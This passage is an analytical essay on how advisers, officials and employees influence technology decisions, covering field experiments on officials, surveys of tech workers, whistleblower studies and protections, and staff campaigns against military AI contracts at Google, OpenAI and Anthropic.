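The government has also closed many committees. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* cites a count by the journal *Nature* of more than 100 closed science committees, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 in 2025 alone. The White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", and NASA said it had merged several of its own into one. Critics say agencies will lose independent views and practical knowledge. Hilary Babcock, who sat on a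 committee on hospital infections, says the CDC no longer updates its guidance on a dangerous drug-resistant fungus.

Nobody has measured how much influence these committees had, so nobody knows how much disappeared with them. Juan Meza, a mathematician and former adviser, recalls that one committee advised the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers, and that the department's leaders reluctantly followed the advice. If his memory is right, this is better evidence of influence than most cases in which the FDA's decision matched a committee's vote, because the department's leaders seem to have wanted something else.

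### Experiments on officials

Field experiments can separate the influence of expert advice from agreement with it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor described several randomised trials in which such letters had increased payment, and handed out a short summary. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

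About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10.3 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised it by about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues estimated the effect of attending by, in effect, dividing the difference between the two groups by the difference in attendance. This avoids comparing mayors who chose to attend with mayors who didn't, since those who attended may already have been keener on new ideas.

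In Dahl's terms, M was about 0.10 for the session and 0.04 for the invitation. The estimate for attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points. Hjort and colleagues also can't tell what persuaded the mayors. Those who attended, and their tax officials, ended up with more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, but a recommendation alone might have been just as effective.

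In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then saw the result of a real study. On average they revised their guesses about a third of the way toward the result, and roughly a quarter didn't revise them at all.

Persuading an official may not be enough to change policy. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a group of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. A typical trial tested whether a clearer letter made people more likely to pay a fine. The study did not randomise what officials knew, so it can show what was associated with adoption but can't prove what caused it. But conditions for using the evidence were close to ideal, because the changes were cheap, the cities had helped to design them, and the evidence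 came from their own residents.

The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The results of the trials made surprisingly little difference:

| Result or type of trial | Share adopted |
| --- | --- |
| No improvement, or a worse result | 25% |
| Improvement, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
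| Created a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. A city that did only had to change the wording. Otherwise, somebody had to find the staff and set up a routine, and usually nobody did. Researchers and other forecasters had expected adoption rates for the two kinds of trial to differ by 11 percentage points, but they differed by 55. City employees said it would have helped most if their leaders had made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful things.

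DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session had persuaded more of the municipalities that already sent reminders than of those that didn't, but they note that another model could explain the same data.

Officials may also misread evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them the results of two invented studies, randomly varying whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected and whether they came with wide margins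 of error, narrow ones or none.

People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. Together these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to be too confident about it. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about such programmes. People responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they were told its size instead of its margin of error.

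Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news among Brazilian officials and didn't find it, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. So it is uncertain how general this bias is.

### From reminder letters to contested technologies

A reminder letter costs little, brings in money and has no powerful opponents. An official who restricts a profitable technology will face opposition from the people who profit from it, and Hjort and colleagues warn that new beliefs may change policy less readily when the policy is expensive or politically sensitive. The evidence about a technology's dangers is also usually weaker. Six published studies supported the reminder letters, but researchers cannot test a catastrophe in a randomised trial. A single briefing about a dangerous technology would therefore probably change fewer decisions than the session in Brazil did.

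But a 45-minute talk is very little advice. Advisers who see a minister every week for years can answer objections and raise the subject again when a decision is near. The Brazilian result is therefore not an upper limit on what a well-placed expert can do.

The finding about US cities may carry over better, because organisations find it hard to start new routines whatever the subject. If it does, an expert should have more success adding a test to an existing review than persuading an organisation to set up a new review. Inertia would also make it harder to stop a project that has staff and a budget, which fits the FDA's slowness to act on products already on sale.

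The preference for good news would be a serious problem for anyone who gives warnings. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, good news meant that a programme worked better than people had expected. An official who favours a technology would presumably hear "it's safe" as good news, and might then give more weight to a reassuring expert than to a worried one who is equally well informed. Nobody has tested this on officials who decide about dangerous technologies.

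FDA decisions are more like these disputes than reminder letters are, because lives and a lot of money depend on them. But the law lets the FDA keep a drug off the market until the company has shown that it is safe and effective, and the agency's staff can judge the evidence themselves. A government deciding about a new technology often has neither that power nor that expertise, so it may depend more on outside experts or on the companies that want to sell the technology.

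An experiment on national decisions about whether to use a dangerous technology is probably impossible, because too few governments make them. Hjort and colleagues studied more than 1,800 municipalities and could only just distinguish the effect from zero. There are about 200 national governments, and far fewer ever face such a decision about a particular technology. Researchers could still randomise smaller things, such as which legislators receive a briefing, and see whether those legislators ask different questions or vote differently.

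## Employees who object: surveys, interviews, experiments and whistleblower cases

Unlike experts on an advisory committee, engineers who think their employer's product is harmful usually have to raise the concern themselves, with the people who set their pay. Some say nothing, some complain to a manager, and a few refuse the work, quit or go to the authorities. Researchers have studied these responses through interviews, surveys, a laboratory experiment and collections of whistleblower cases. Most of this evidence comes from people who did object, so it is hard to tell how many kept quiet.

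### Software engineers

In 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on (*It's about power*, 2023). The researchers recruited participants through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Engineers without concerns had little reason to reply, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, but it is more useful for showing what happens to engineers who have them.

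The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business the concern called into question. One engineer found an error in safety software for construction cranes, and his company investigated eagerly because there had been several high-profile crane accidents. The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for review. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the whole business but never complained, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

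Some engineers got their way by giving a reason other than their ethical objection. One researcher, worried about software that identifies people from their faces, persuaded his managers to build a less intrusive tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too small for the original plan. His approach resembles the proposals Shlegeris recommends to safety staff at a reluctant AI company, which require little from the company. Because the researcher argued from team size, his company's records would probably show a staffing problem and no ethical objection, and a historian could easily miss his influence.

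Threats to leave sometimes worked. One man refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Resignations had mixed results, as the replaceability argument would predict. One contractor's client hired someone else, and he wished he had stayed and done the job badly. Another heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. These are the engineers' own accounts, and people may remember their resignations as more effective than they were.

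Money and immigration status affected who felt able to object. One engineer no longer needed his salary after receiving a life insurance payment, while immigrants on work visas risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Hostile managers discouraged complaints, and so did friendly managers, whom people didn't want to upset.

### Product managers

The engineers often believed they had to convince a product manager, who decides what a team builds and when it is ready. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the US and Britain, about the responsible use of generative AI. The managers generally saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors had set, and didn't think it was up to them to block a product on ethical grounds. Some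 assumed another team had already dealt with the problem, so an engineer's objection can reach a manager who believes somebody else is handling it.

In the survey, 77% said that nobody had made clear what responsible use meant, and 37% said they lacked incentives for it. About 80% had taken at least one precaution, but the easier ones were more common. Some 47% had taken steps to protect private data, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave.

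People whose companies had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. If 5% of people without a policy had done it, their odds would be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of 0.76, which is a probability of 43%, so people with a policy would be nearly nine times as likely to have done it, rather than 14 times. The policy may not have caused this large difference, because a company that cares about safety is likely to write a policy and also pay for tests. The survey is also weak evidence about companies that build frontier models, because only half of the respondents were product managers and anyone who used a chatbot at work could qualify.

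Interviews by a University of Manchester team led to a similar conclusion. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers could readily describe the dangers of their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority or time to add them. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, argues that more ethics training won't solve this problem. She may be right, though engineers who didn't act have an obvious reason to blame their employer.

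### How many stay silent

Surveys of the wider industry suggest that many technical staff do work they have doubts about. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a Norwegian study of 421 software developers, more than half of whom regretted the social effects of something they had worked on for their current employer. When asked about a feature that would restrict certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, 74% said they would build it, though some of them may think such tools are justified and so would not be acting against their conscience.

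*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. But the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety. Someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales figure could have answered yes, so 82% is too high an estimate of how many have hidden a safety concern.

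Evidence about staff at the leading AI companies comes mostly from journalists. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described worries that employees had shared for a report the US government commissioned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. That is too many to be just a few disgruntled employees, but they may not be representative, because the companies employ thousands of people and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

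The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey of staff at six of these companies. The survey includes trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to catch impostors. It should give better figures than the journalists can, although employees who distrust their employer will probably be more willing to take part.

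### What people predict and what they do

In 2012, psychologists at VU University in Amsterdam tested whether people object as often as they expect to. A stern experimenter told each of 149 students about an earlier study in which he had kept six people completely isolated, unable to see or hear. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two asked to stop. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, and he asked each participant to write a statement persuading friends to sign up. The statement had to sound enthusiastic and leave out the harm.

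The experimenter had made up the isolation study. He left each participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a research committee, so that anyone who thought the study was unethical could report him anonymously. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and a typical student would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported him |
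| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions about themselves | 4% | 32% | 65% |
| Predictions about a typical student | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| What participants did | 77% | 14% | 9% |

Nine of the 14 whistleblowers wrote the statement the experimenter wanted before reporting him. Including them, 83% of all participants wrote it. Personality tests showed no significant differences among those who obeyed, refused and reported, though 14 whistleblowers are too few to rule out moderate differences.

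Employees know more about the danger than these students did and have longer to think, which could make them more likely to object, but they also have much more to lose. Some students may also have thought a report was pointless, because the experimenter had told them the committee already knew about the suffering. So the 9% figure is a poor guide to how many employees would object. The gap between predictions and behaviour is more likely to apply to employees too. Several engineers at Thiokol opposed the Challenger launch, but none spoke up when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed. Experts who join a company intending to object if it does something dangerous probably overestimate the chance that they will.

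People also misjudge why others report wrongdoing. In research that Chicago Booth Review describes, concern for others and loyalty were linked to whistleblowing, but participants greatly overestimated how much organisational factors mattered. This is some reason to doubt engineers who blame their silence entirely on company culture. It is a weaker objection to Smith and colleagues' findings, because even a brave product manager needs staff and money to run an audit.

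### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Where the record was unclear, the paper gives a range. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the rate is given as 57–67%.

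| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
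| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Many of these people had mixed motives. Even if a whistleblower is disgruntled, as the company claims, the danger they report may be real.

Half the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but nearly all of them eventually went outside it. Beri and Baker note that other research has found the same pattern. This doesn't show that internal objections usually fail, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem after the first complaint has no reason to go to a regulator or a newspaper, and so won't appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

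In all 30 cases, the whistleblower's report had some effect, so the sample can't show how often whistleblowing works. Leaving out failures could also distort the figure for retaliation. Suppose 100 people report a danger, 60 of them suffer retaliation, half of those 60 give up, and everyone else succeeds. Of the 70 successes, only 30, or 43%, will have suffered retaliation. But journalists may prefer stories about people who suffered for speaking out, which would push the figure up. The sample is also small, so even if it were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

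Only a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, and slightly more concerned fraud. Investigators can usually check a report of fraud against accounts and invoices, but a researcher who thinks an AI model might one day escape human control has less evidence to give them.

### Rewards

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

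Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money recovered, and health care companies get much of their income from the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries without these rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily an employee can spot a false bill, but the gap is large enough that rewards probably explain some of it.

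Only four of the people in Beri and Baker's sample used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, modelled on the SEC's programme, which pays 10–30% of the penalty that results from a tip. They acknowledge that rewards attract bad tips. In 2024 the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

A bigger problem with copying this for AI is that the reward is a share of a penalty, so there is no reward if the company has broken no law. Even when it has, the penalty may be small by the industry's standards. California's AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and offers no reward. If it paid 30%, a whistleblower could get at most $300,000 for exposing one violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares to keep the right to criticise the company.

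### AI insiders who spoke up

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes six named people at AI and other technology companies and 16 anonymous disclosures. In all six named cases, the company changed something afterwards. But AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70, and people who speak up without effect are less likely to become known.

Some of the claims of influence are also weak. AIWI credits Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla with contributing to a recall of 2 million vehicles, but American regulators had begun investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system in 2021, before his disclosures became public. Google dropped a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned over it, but about 1,400 of his colleagues had also signed a letter about the project. AIWI says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's law, and in another that the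 direct link is unknown.

The consequences for the employees are easier to establish. Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and about £10,000 in compensation, but he remains unemployed. Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. According to a blog post that AIWI cites, more than 500 former OpenAI employees had signed similar promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the policy in May 2024 and told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the agreements.

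Most of the recent insiders have stayed anonymous, but anonymity offers less protection than it used to. AIWI includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with company records and work out which employees had seen the information.

### Dangers that break no law

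A month after the dispute over OpenAI's agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies for four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
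- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The employees wanted promises from the companies because the law gave them little protection. California already protected employees who reported a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, 2025), but much of what worried AI staff was legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This could be dangerous and break a public promise, yet an employee who reported it might have had no protection. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of conduct.

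Lawmakers have since tried to fill this gap either by protecting people who report dangerous but legal conduct or by making more of that conduct illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of both. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company in Bommasani and colleagues' example would now be breaking the law, and any employee who reported this should qualify for California's older protections. But each company writes its own framework and can leave out commitments it doesn't want to make.

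| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's older law | All employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies or the company |
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks | Violations of SB 53 and lawful catastrophic dangers | The state attorney general, federal authorities or the company |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities, and the public in some cases |
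| Proposed US federal law | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law and substantial, specific dangers | Regulators, Congress or the company |

When no law has been broken, SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if it is catastrophic, which roughly means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would not protect a researcher who thinks a chatbot is driving vulnerable users to suicide one at a time. It also would not protect an engineer outside the safety team who was the first to notice that a model could help make a biological weapon, unless the company had also broken a law.

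The EU mostly relies on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, so an employee can report a failure to do so as a breach. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, the act's whistleblower protections apply from August 2026. They also cover people who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they may do little for the many AI researchers who work in California.

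The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover more American employees than SB 53 and wouldn't require a danger to be catastrophic. It would let people who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay, and it would void agreements that waive these rights. Like SB 53, it wouldn't protect anyone who went to the press, although the letter's signers had asked for that protection. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

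Some companies have improved their whistleblowing policies. Without waiting for legislation, these policies can cover dangers that break no law, but employees still have to trust them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for routing complaints through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI has since updated its policy. In *Call on AI companies*, an insider at one company expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channel, and probably not dismissal. The law can do little about such consequences, because it is hard to prove that someone missed a promotion for raising a concern.

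A protected report also affects a release only if whoever receives it can act on it. California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53 but can't use the law to block a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. An employee could therefore have more influence on a release by reporting the same evidence to the Commission than to the attorney general.

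## Staff campaigns against military contracts at AI companies

Google employees who didn't want to build AI for the American military had nothing illegal to report to a regulator, so they had to persuade their managers. They succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026, which makes Google a rare example of a company facing a similar demand from its employees twice.

### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Google's leaders resisted at first, but in June they announced that they wouldn't renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

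The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the final number of signatures was roughly 4,000 and that at least 12 employees resigned. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars and expired in March 2019. Google's new principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

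The campaign probably had a large effect on Google, whose managers had no other obvious reason to give up work they had just defended. It had much less effect on the Pentagon, because other companies took over the work. The Next Web names Palantir, a data analysis company, and *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft. By Dahl's measure, the staff's influence on whether Google renewed the contract may have been well above a half, but their influence on whether the military used AI to analyse drone video was close to zero.

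Staff also had to start again with each new project. In August 2018 they learned of Google's secret work on the censored Chinese search engine that Jack Poulson resigned over. Two organisers complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Principles that rule out whole categories of work should solve this problem, but Google's managers had written the company's principles and could rewrite them.

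### Google's return to military work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves.

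In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a staff service built on Gemini, Google's AI model. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

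### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never publicly given an American company, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

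Anthropic said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Pentagon officials said they didn't want to do either, but that a private company shouldn't have the final say over how the military uses its tools. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Hegseth also argued that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

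The Pentagon's argument about who should decide is serious, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that, according to legal experts, agencies can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and have AI analyse it, which would amount to mass surveillance.

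The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

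Anthropic's refusal shows what executives with formal authority can do, but it isn't evidence that staff campaigns work, because the public letters came from employees of other companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the talks collapsing, and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to lawful use.

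### Letters, a court brief and a resignation

As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signers argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, most of them from Google.

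OpenAI made its deal on 27 February anyway. It said the contract protected the limits Anthropic had wanted, though critics found loopholes. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The protests probably had some influence on the terms, although the staff's part is hard to separate from the customers'.

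On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signing in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. They argued that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole American AI industry.

The New York Times reported later that month that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of the 2018 Maven protests. The signatures on the brief added to their fear that Google might back out again. A company known for giving in to staff can lose contracts, which gives its managers a reason to refuse staff demands the next time.

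### One researcher's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the spring trying to keep Google from signing a military contract. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives his side of whom he approached and what they did. He is openly disappointed in several of the people he names, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of them.

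Turner started in January with a different goal. After federal officers shot two people dead, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. Turner thought the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but would care about losing a few stars. He chose Dean, who had publicly criticised immigration enforcement and had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Dean suggested that he write to Hassabis, to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and to the head of its cloud business. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March.

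When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner was at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in Paris. He asked two famous researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for public statements. Bengio's office declined. Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, agreed to try if he had time, and he criticised the Pentagon from the stage. The association promised to poll its members about a joint statement, but Turner says it never did.

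Turner used an internal Google DeepMind discussion channel to call for support for Anthropic. He privately asked colleagues who reacted with a heart to sign a petition to Dean, and about 250 people signed within a day or two. Turner also introduced Dean to the court brief, and says he was responsible for eight of its 18 signatures from DeepMind.

Senior managers kept telling him not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why they probably would, citing Google's government contracts, its antitrust troubles and its record of complying in smaller matters. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

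On 17 March Turner brought a 25-page proposal to his lunch with Dean. It included contract language that prohibited autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would list each time they did. Turner proposed that Dean lead the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner doesn't describe the rest of the conversation.

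He then messaged Hassabis directly on 1 April. Hassabis told him to get the proposal evaluated by two senior policy staff, who at first didn't answer. One eventually referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited about it but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and again got no reply. Google signed its deal before anyone had told him yes or no.

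The policy staff may have been busy or thought the proposal was hopeless. Turner admits the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He hoped Google would then walk away, and he thinks Dean could have made that happen by threatening to leave. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never made the threat. This is weak evidence, since Dean could have made the threat and failed.

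Turner deliberately built his plan around one person, Dean. He feared that if it depended on several senior people, Google could offer them huge bonuses to stay, and the rest would give in once a few accepted. If each person had an 80% chance of holding out, a threat that required all five members of a group would survive with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, compared with 0.8 for one person acting alone. But if any three of the five were enough, it would survive about 94% of the time. Relying on Dean was therefore the better plan only if he mattered far more than anyone else, or if one person's change of heart would have discouraged the others, and Turner seems to have believed both.

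### The contract and the departures

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google wouldn't be able to see what the military did with its models. Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Like the Franck Report in 1945, the letter came too late, although other staff letters had made similar demands since February.

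Google's contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety settings (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). OpenAI's contract looks stricter, but the company has published only part of it.

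Google told the Washington Examiner that it supports the government in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation, and that offering its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to help national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote to staff that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

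| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Pentagon wanted | Analysis of drone video | Gemini for any lawful purpose |
| When staff protested | During the contract, before renewal | During negotiations, from February |
| Signatures on the main letter | About 3,000 in April, later about 4,000 | About 600 on the day of signing, later about 1,000 |
| Known protest resignations at Google | At least 12 | At least 3 by October |
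| What Google did | Let the contract lapse and published principles | Signed and defended the deal |
| Other suppliers | Took over the work | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed |

Turner left after the deal. René Mayrhofer, a security director for Google's Android software, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the April letter, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned in October over Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. All three left too late to affect the contract, though their departures could still make Google more careful about the next one.

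Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues. Turner praises him for honouring his pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon, so it shouldn't count as a protest.

### Scarce talent and shared culture

Belfield attributed the successes of 2018 to the researchers' shared culture and bargaining power. Researchers went to the same few conferences and had similar ideas about responsibility, which made them something like an epistemic community. Companies were paying AI specialists with little experience between $300,000 and $500,000 a year and couldn't easily replace them. Hassabis had made a similar argument in 2019, when he said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they were scarce. Google also depended on ordinary consumers, who might react to bad publicity.

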